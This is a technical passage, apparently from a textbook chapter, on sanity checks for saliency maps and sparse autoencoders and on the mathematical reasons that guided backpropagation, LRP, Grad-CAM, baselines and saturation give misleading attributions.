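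An unstable map may be faithful to an unstable model. For example, the gradient of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. The map reverses even though the score is 1 at both points. Both maps are right, because only an increase in the smaller number raises the minimum. The Shapley values are (½, ½) at both points, so someone who needs one explanation for a group of similar inputs may prefer them, but their stability doesn't make the gradient wrong. When a map changes and the score does not, the evaluator can cover the newly highlighted region in both versions of the image. If covering it lowers the score only in the version whose map highlights it, the model's behavior has changed too.

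Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* directly compares changes in the map with changes in the score. Tan divides an image into patches, hides random selections of them thousands of times, and records how much the score and the map change. Each patch then has one sensitivity for the score and one for the map, and the result is the rank correlation between the two across patches. Nearly all methods averaged above 0.6 on handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the inputs layer by layer, fell from 0.609 on digits to −0.012 on small color photographs, about the level of a random map.

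Tan's masks remove whole patches, a much larger change than an ordinary stability test makes, and Tan acknowledges that they can produce images unlike anything in the training data. The underlying principle also has exceptions, such as a linear model, where the score changes with every input but the gradient is the same everywhere. Tan's method would find no difference in how the features affect the map, even though the map is exactly right.

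### Replacing what the model has learned

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map looks the same after random numbers replace them, it can't contain information about what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test, which they call cascading randomization:

1. Compute maps for a set of images with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the maps again.
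3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the original ones.

They applied the test in 17 stages to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Drawing the random weights from a different distribution gave the same results. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

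In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing the images, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

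### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Both tests need a measure of similarity, and the choice affects the verdict. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one map and $s_i$ in the other, and no two pixels in a map tie, then for $n$ pixels

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and near 0 when the maps are unrelated. Many programs take absolute values before ranking, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. For example, if four pixels have attributions $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ in one map and $(-4, 3, -2, 1)$ in another, the correlation is −1 with signed values and 1 with absolute values.

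The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares maps patch by patch. If patches $A$ and $B$ have means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $v_{AB}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the range of the values. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Adebayo and colleagues also used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a picture. "Gradient" here means a change across the map, not the derivative of the score. The similarity of two maps is the correlation between their histograms.

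### Which methods passed

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the maps are compared using signed or absolute values.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
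|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive importance |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline of the object remains, signs change |

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized many of a model's layers, its integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. The map's rank correlation with the original also stayed high when they compared absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

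The model $f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $x = (1, 6)$ shows how the input alone can preserve a feature ranking after the weights are randomized. Gradient times input gives $(2, 3)$, so the second feature ranks first. If we replace the weights with independent random numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$ from a normal distribution centered on zero, the attributions become $(w_1, 6w_2)$. When the software discards signs, the second feature still ranks first about 89% of the time, because 6 is much larger than 1. With signs kept, it ranks first only half the time.

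Deciding whether a method passes also takes judgment, because Adebayo and colleagues set no cutoff. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM passed even though its SSIM values were close to the highest of any method, those for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may give any two of them a high SSIM. SmoothGrad's result also needs interpretation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing, but notes that its map turns into a noisy edge detector, not complete noise.

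### The dispute over signs and zeros

The dispute over signs began with an earlier workshop paper. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks gave visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a reply, *A Note about*, arguing that two choices in the analysis had produced the similarity.

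One choice was to include pixels whose attribution can't change. Integrated gradients gives a pixel exactly zero if it equals the baseline, whatever the network's weights. The baseline was black, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly found that two random positive maps with zeros at the same half of the pixels have a correlation above 0.8, and with 80% zeros it is about 0.98. When they left these pixels out, the correlation between maps from trained and random networks fell to about 0.4. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gave two maps with nearly the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the brightness of the pixels.

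The other choice was to take absolute values. With signs kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out that as they randomized the network, the sum of the attributions shrank towards zero along with the score. Saliency pictures usually rescale every map to the same range, which hides this change.

Adebayo and colleagues responded in the longer *Sanity Checks* paper by reporting correlations with and without signs. They also argued that properties such as the sum do not affect how people perceive the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly had conceded that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that their own reply did not show that the methods are trustworthy.

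Each side is right about a different form of the map. The signed attributions of integrated gradients depend on the model's weights, but a picture of their absolute values can look much the same when the weights are randomized. An evaluator should therefore test the map in the form that users will see. If a hospital's software displays absolute values in a single color, a passing result for signed values doesn't apply to that display.

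### The dispute over the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images can make a good method fail the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' saliency maps can then be similar even though the method depends on the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show one centered object.

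They express this as a problem of causation. The task determines both the images and what the trained model learns, so an evaluator needs to vary the task to isolate the effect of the model. Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random model. They measure the effect of training as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

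Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. The network trained on this task was right about 77% of the time. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

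These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to a model's weights, but its failure on ordinary photographs still stands. Yona and Greenfeld support their case mainly with example maps, which readers have to judge by eye. Their revised test is also easier to pass, because a large difference on one artificial task can make the average nonzero even if the maps barely differ on natural ones. They recognize that the test may now be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and suggest comparing methods on particular tasks instead. Evaluators can learn more from images with several things a model could rely on, such as a chest X-ray with both lungs and a hospital's mark, than from a digit on a black background.

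### What random weights leave in place

Guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient methods on randomization tests. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions each map ranked highest, the model's score fell further for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for the gradient methods. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gives two reasons why the randomization results can mislead.

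The first is that noise gets excellent results. If two maps have no covariance, the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

$$\frac{k_2}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Two unrelated noise maps with equal means, variances of 0.05 and $k_2 = 0.001$ have a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.01. A program that output new random numbers each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the model's weights, although it never used them. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from that noise.

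The second reason is that randomizing only the top layers leaves much of the model's behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so the grass should be dark in a faithful map both before and after randomization. Regions with strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. With random weights, when the strong inputs' contribution is positive, the weak inputs have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections that copy activations past a layer. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

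Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but conclude that a randomization test can only show whether there is an effect. The size of the effect can't be used to rank the methods that pass. This is persuasive, and it undermines any table in which lower similarity means a better explanation. It is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, since Adebayo and colleagues saw no change even with every layer randomized. Guided backpropagation's good result in the blurring test isn't decisive either, because in photographs of a single object, a map that traces outlines may find regions that matter to the classifier without using what the classifier has learned.

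### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, further developed two fixes from the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version deals with noise by averaging the maps of $N$ slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing models. They recommend at least 50 copies. Averaging made gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for only part of the difference.

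The efficient version avoids similarity measures. It randomizes the whole network and calculates the relative rise in the complexity of the map:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose attributions fall in bin $b$ of a histogram. Suppose 90% of the original map's pixels are in one bin and 10% are in another, so its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's pixels are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is about 3.3. A program that outputs random attributions scores about 0, because its maps have about the same entropy before and after the network is randomized.

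The ranking of methods changed considerably, with guided backpropagation moving above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaved under minor and severe disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each repaired test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small and no test scored above 0.74. The efficient version did not always rank random attributions last.

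Another weakness of the efficient test is that it uses a histogram, which records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If randomizing the weights moved the highlight from the lungs to the hospital's mark without changing its size or brightness, the result would be zero even though the map had changed. The test is therefore more useful as a supplement to rank correlation than as a replacement.

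The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some extent when the model was randomized, so by their standard all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. This includes guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged to fail. Without an agreed threshold for how much a map must change, a small change can be counted as either a pass or a failure.

Recent papers address some of these criticisms. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes networks from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results for fully randomized networks and omits SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found, but still ranks absolute values.

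### Object detectors and language models

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. The maps were scored on visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the map resembled an edge detector's output. Each of the four methods got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients got 5 points each, and both versions of guided backpropagation got 1 each.

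Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. However, guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so its good result on that detector is a result for the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced checkerboard patterns that shifted when the weights changed, but SSIM stayed high because the patterns resembled each other. The weight test used only 15 images, so the study is better evidence that a method's test results on one model do not carry over to another than that one detector is easier to explain.

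They also trained an SSD detector of marine debris on random labels and noisy boxes. All the explanations changed, but for some classes they changed mostly in texture and intensity. Averaging over classes could therefore hide a method's failure on one of them.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which explain a language model's internal activations instead of marking parts of its input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a small number of active units, called latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to a concept. To score the latents, researchers have one language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then measure how well a model can predict from the description when the latent is active.

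In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. A control that gave the model fresh noise in place of each word scored near chance, so the measure could detect a complete lack of structure. Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, whereas those in random models still mostly responded to one or a few. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

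Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. For targeted edits of the model's answers, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72. Some of these baselines could still learn a good deal. One that could adjust its random directions within a limit accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder and 58% for a baseline with completely fixed directions.

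Both results show flaws in the scores, and trained autoencoders may still find something real. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine control. Saliency maps need the same control because a quality score that is as high for a random model as for a trained one is not evidence that the map shows what the model learned.

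### What a pass or a fail permits

If a map stays the same after random numbers replace every weight, nobody can use it to debug that model on those images, because it would have looked the same if the model had learned nothing. This conclusion is safe only if the evaluator has randomized the whole network, left out pixels that must be zero, and used images on which a trained and a random model should behave differently. A method that fails on one network may still work on others. Adebayo and colleagues add that such a map may still contain information about the network's architecture, but few users want only that information.

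A failed label test means that the map does not reflect the relationship between images and labels, so it can't show whether a classifier learned signs of pneumonia or a shortcut. A failed stability test supports a weaker conclusion, since the model itself may be unstable. We can safely conclude only that the map describes one exact input and that a doctor should not apply it to similar films.

Two controls help the evaluator interpret the similarity scores. An edge detector produces the same map after the model's weights are randomized, so its similarity is exactly 1, while a map of fresh random numbers has a signed rank correlation near 0. The evaluator can repeat the test with several sets of random weights and see where the method's scores fall between these two values. The edge detector fails the randomization test, and the random numbers fail the stability test because they change completely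 even when the image does not.

A saliency map can pass both the input-change and randomized-model checks and still be wrong. For example, multiplying every value in a gradient map by −1 makes evidence for pneumonia appear as evidence against it. The reversed map is exactly as stable as the original under small input changes and responds the same way to random weights. To tell the two maps apart, an evaluator has to change the parts of the image that the map marks and see whether the model's score rises or falls.

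## Why some saliency methods fail

A randomization or stability check can show that a saliency method has a fault without revealing its cause. The cause matters because some faults are built into a method's formula and affect every map it produces, while others disappear with a different baseline value. Most faults are visible in the maps, so an evaluator who knows the mathematics can often guess the cause from two or three of them.

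### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back from the score to the input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this does in a small convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing that a map could show. A patch of the image and a filter of the same size are both lists of numbers, so we can picture them as arrows. The argument has four steps:

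1. A filter is active on a patch only if the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, because the ReLU replaces negative responses with zero.
2. When many filters point in random directions, the sideways parts of the active ones cancel, and their sum points along the patch.
3. The gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight in the class score. Random weights are negative as often as positive, so the result is noise.
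4. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. All the remaining multipliers are positive, so the sum points along the patch again. With every patch back in its place, the map is approximately the original image, whichever class the user asks about.

If $w$ is a filter, $V$ its weight in the class score, $y$ the patch and $c$ the standard deviation of the random weights, the average contribution of a filter is

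$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, V)\;\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\;w\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

With $V$ in place of $\max(0, V)$, the average is zero.

An example with four filters is enough to show the effect. Suppose the patch is $(1, 0)$ and the active filters are unit vectors at 67.5, 22.5, −22.5 and −67.5 degrees to it. Their weights in the pneumonia score are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the signs are reversed in the score for no pneumonia.

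| | Map for "pneumonia" | Map for "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1.08) | (0, −1.08) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.31, 0.54) | (1.31, −0.54) |

The gradient reverses when the class changes, but guided backpropagation mostly reproduces the patch for both classes. With more filters, the second number would shrink towards zero.

Small filters make the input image easy to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that a fairly accurate copy requires at most thousands of filters, each covering 3 by 3 color pixels. A network that connected every hidden unit to every pixel gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

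Training makes the recovery of the image partial, because trained filters respond to edges and other patterns. Plain patches of background drop out and the outline of the object remains, which is why the maps look so convincing. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class because different units in the first fully connected layer have similar histograms of weights. This argument is weak, since two units can have identical histograms with the weights in different places. Their experiments support the conclusion better. Across 10,000 images, switching the class changed guided backpropagation maps far less than gradient maps. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

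A sign that a saliency method has failed is a crisp outline that stays the same when the user requests a map for a class that is not in the picture.

### Some backward rules ignore the last layers

One popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) counts only positive contributions when it divides the score among the units of each layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that this version loses track of the class it is supposed to explain:

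1. Each layer multiplies the list of shares by a matrix. Because the rule ignores negative contributions, no entry of the matrix is negative.
2. Multiplying by such a matrix mixes the shares. Whatever list goes in, the result is a positive combination of the same few columns.
3. Each further layer mixes again, so the possible results lie in an ever narrower cone.
4. After enough layers, every starting list leads to the same direction. The last layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and software removes the scale when it displays the map.

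Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its share to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with everything in the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with everything in the second.

| Layers passed | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
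| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

After ten layers the two explanations differ by less than 0.00001.

Sixt and colleagues found similar behavior in two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They sent random lists of numbers back through each network and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two lists point the same way. For most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on a picture that contained both animals. The last layer produces the network's final decision, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network classified the picture as a cat.

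DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input, was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested that did not converge. It lets positive and negative shares influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is strong evidence that discarding negative signals causes the problem. A common fix uses a gradient-like rule for the last few layers and a convergent rule for the earlier layers. On VGG-16, this changed which regions were bright, but not which details stood out within a region.

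The mathematics does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single explanation for both kinds of rule, based on the geometry of active filters. As they replaced the ordinary backward rule with a modified one in more layers, starting from the top, the cosine similarity between map and image rose steadily. They also tested Binder and colleagues' suggestion that strong activations keep these maps stable. Using only the weakest tenth of the active units in a high layer gave nearly the same maps as using only the strongest tenth, so activation strength is not the main reason for the stability.

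Zheng and colleagues also found that the top layers can affect the maps. Replacing these layers' weights with random ones left the maps much the same, but setting nearly all the weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. They present this as evidence against the convergence theory, but it may not be, because the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles, and zeroing most of a layer's weights can produce both. The result does show that a map can depend on a layer's weights even if randomizing them barely changes it.

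Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' software kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The reported lack of change in a fully randomized network is therefore unreliable. Guided backpropagation does depend on early filters, which determine the patches that survive, but the finding that it is insensitive to later layers still holds.

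Few people noticed this failure because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the usual test photographs contain one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They add that ignoring the class may be harmless in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local detail is enough and the image contains little evidence against the disease.

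### A random filter already finds edges

Outlines can appear in a map even when a method calculates the gradient correctly. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with one random 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a final step that adds up all the outputs. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. A pixel affects only the nine responses around it, and only the active ones pass the effect on, so

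$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\;w_{km}$$

The formula depends on which responses around the pixel are active, not on the pixel's brightness. In an even region, either all nine responses are active or none are, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, and the gradient changes.

In an example with a single row of pixels, the filter's response at each pixel is twice the value of the pixel on the right, minus the pixel's own value, minus twice the value of the pixel on the left. The row continues evenly in both directions.

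| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Response | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Gradient of the score | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only two responses are positive, and the score is their sum, 10. The gradient is zero everywhere except around the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. If the filter's signs were reversed, the gradient would be 1 in the uniform regions and would still jump at the edge.

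This map is faithful because the network's score depends on those four pixels and no others nearby. A faithful method can therefore produce outlines, but they are not evidence of learning, because an untrained filter produces them too. On a chest X-ray, they would probably appear along every rib and collarbone. The derivation covers only one filter whose outputs all count positively. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and Nie and colleagues found that the gradient looks like noise when there are many filters and random weights of both signs.

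### Multiplying by the image

Several methods multiply the gradient by the input, or nearly do. Wang and colleagues note that one form of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, up to scale. A pixel's brightness can then outweigh the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose a dark lung pixel has brightness 0.1 and a derivative of 3, while a pixel of the hospital's metal token has brightness 0.9 and a derivative of 0.5. The products are 0.3 and 0.45, so the token pixel ranks first even though the model is six times as sensitive to the lung pixel.

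Now suppose the software stores the film as a negative and someone has adjusted the model to give the same scores. The brightness values become 0.9 and 0.1, and the derivatives become −3 and −0.5. The products are −2.7 and −0.05, so the lung now ranks first by a wide margin, although the patient and the diagnosis are the same.

When a saliency method multiplies its scores by the input pixel values, a pixel with the value zero gets zero importance, however much it affects the model's output. The photograph is recognizable in the resulting map, and its black areas are blank.

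### Shifted inputs and baseline values

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this weakness into a test. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Adding a constant $m$ to the input changes what a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives, but a new bias cancels the change exactly:

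$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both. They also tried a shift that added a checkerboard pattern to every image.

| Method | Same constant added to every pixel | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Same map |
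| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest value | Same map | Different map |

After the second shift, the checkerboard itself appeared in the maps that changed. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method it averaged.

The toy model from the first section, $f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $(1, 6)$, gives a numerical example of this. Gradient times input gives $(2, 3)$. If a technician records corner brightness as the difference from a normal value of 4, the input becomes $(1, 2)$ and the model becomes $2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 2$. The score is still 5, but gradient times input is now $(2, 1)$.

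Zero meant "no brightness" in the old units and "normal brightness" in the new ones, so the two maps compare the input with different baselines. If the evaluator shifts the baseline together with the data, integrated gradients gives identical maps for both networks, even with the checkerboard. The error comes from treating zero as a neutral value without checking what it represents in the data.

Different baselines can produce different saliency maps, so even a deliberate choice affects the result. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set and blurred copies of the image as common options. A black baseline can hide important pixels on X-rays, because air looks black. If the air around a collapsed lung is as dark as the baseline, integrated gradients always gives those pixels zero importance, even if the classifier uses them to recognize the condition.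 Computing the map with two or three defensible baselines quickly reveals the problem, because highlights that move between maps depend on the baseline as well as on the model.

### Saturation

The gradient's blind spot on flat stretches of a function also affects units that are merely close to their limit, a problem known as saturation. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, is the standard example:

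$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$$

The sigmoid function has a value of 0.5 and a derivative of 0.25 at $z = 0$. At $z = 6$, its value is 0.998 and its derivative is 0.0025, about a hundred times smaller than at $z = 0$.

Suppose a network has one such unit for cloudiness and another for the hospital's mark, and its score is $f(x) = 4\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2)$. A patient with very cloudy lungs and a faint mark might have $x = (6, 1)$.

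| Method | Cloudiness | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.010 | 0.197 |
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 1.99 | 0.23 |

The gradient is 20 times as large for the mark as for cloudiness. Yet setting cloudiness to 0 would lower the score by 1.99, compared with only 0.23 for the mark. Adebayo and colleagues mention gradient times input as a possible remedy for saturation, but here it only narrows the gap between the two features.

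Saturation inside a network distorts a gradient map more than saturation at the output. A single sigmoid at the very end multiplies every derivative by the same number, and rescaling the map removes that factor. Saturation inside the network shrinks some derivatives and not others, as in the table. An evaluator should suspect internal saturation when a confident prediction has a faint or speckled gradient map, but covering a dark region of that map lowers the score sharply.

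### Grad-CAM's averages and enlarged squares

One reason Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place is that it averages the derivatives over each grid of activations, even if the score rises with the activation in one cell and falls with it in another. For example, one cell could be over the lung and the other over the hospital's mark.

| | Lung | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 4 |
| Derivative of the score | 3 | −1 |
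| Activation times its own derivative | 3 | −4 |
| Activation times the average derivative, 1 (Grad-CAM) | 1 | 4 |

Grad-CAM highlights the mark most strongly, although activity there lowers the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the grids, which gives 3 and −4 here. The two methods agree on a network that averages each grid just before its final layer, because all the cells of a grid then have the same derivative. Sixt and colleagues note that ResNet-50 has this design. An evaluator can therefore tell from the architecture whether Grad-CAM's averaging of derivatives distorts the map.

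Enlarging the grid causes a different error, which also affects HiResCAM. Software stretches a 7 by 7 grid over the whole image as if each cell described only the square beneath it, although a cell's activation depends on a much larger area. A layer of 3 by 3 filters on such a grid combines each cell with its neighbors, so after three of these layers the central cell can depend on all 49. A bright spot over the lung may therefore come from a unit that responds to a token in the corner. The smooth patches look precise only because the software has interpolated between coarse values. Covering the bright patch and the suspected token in turn, and recording the model's score each time, shows which one the score depends on.

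### Unrealistic inputs

LIME, Shapley values and occlusion avoid the difficulties with derivatives, but they run the model on inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. For example, training does not determine what a network should output for a photograph with a third of its segments painted grey.

The problem is easier to overlook in tabular data. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from systolic and diastolic blood pressure. A patient has readings of 150 and 95, and the baseline patient has 90 and 60. To compute Shapley values, software also runs the model on two mixtures of these readings. A patient could have 150 and 60, but nobody has 90 and 95, because systolic pressure is always higher than diastolic. The model outputs 0.9 for the patient, 0.1 for the baseline and 0.5 for the mixture of 150 and 60.

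| Output for the impossible patient | Shapley value, systolic | Shapley value, diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Three models that agree on every real patient can have completely different explanations. No amount of testing on real patients would tell them apart.

Filling in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones avoids creating patients who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many. It also turns the explanation into a claim about the data. It is a warning sign if an explanation changes when the software fills the gaps with blur instead of grey. People can also deliberately make maps misleading by altering the model or the input.

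### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both guarantee completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. They also guarantee linearity, in the sense that if a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these guarantees do not help with some of the questions people most want to answer.

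Their theorem concerns the behavior of the model near the input. Would the score rise if this feature increased a little? Does the score respond to this feature at all? A user looks at the attribution and answers yes or no, by any rule. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood in question.
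- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the neighborhood with simple straight-line behavior outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "yes" across all models for which "yes" is right, and specificity the same for "no". For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

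A coin flip already achieves a total of 1.

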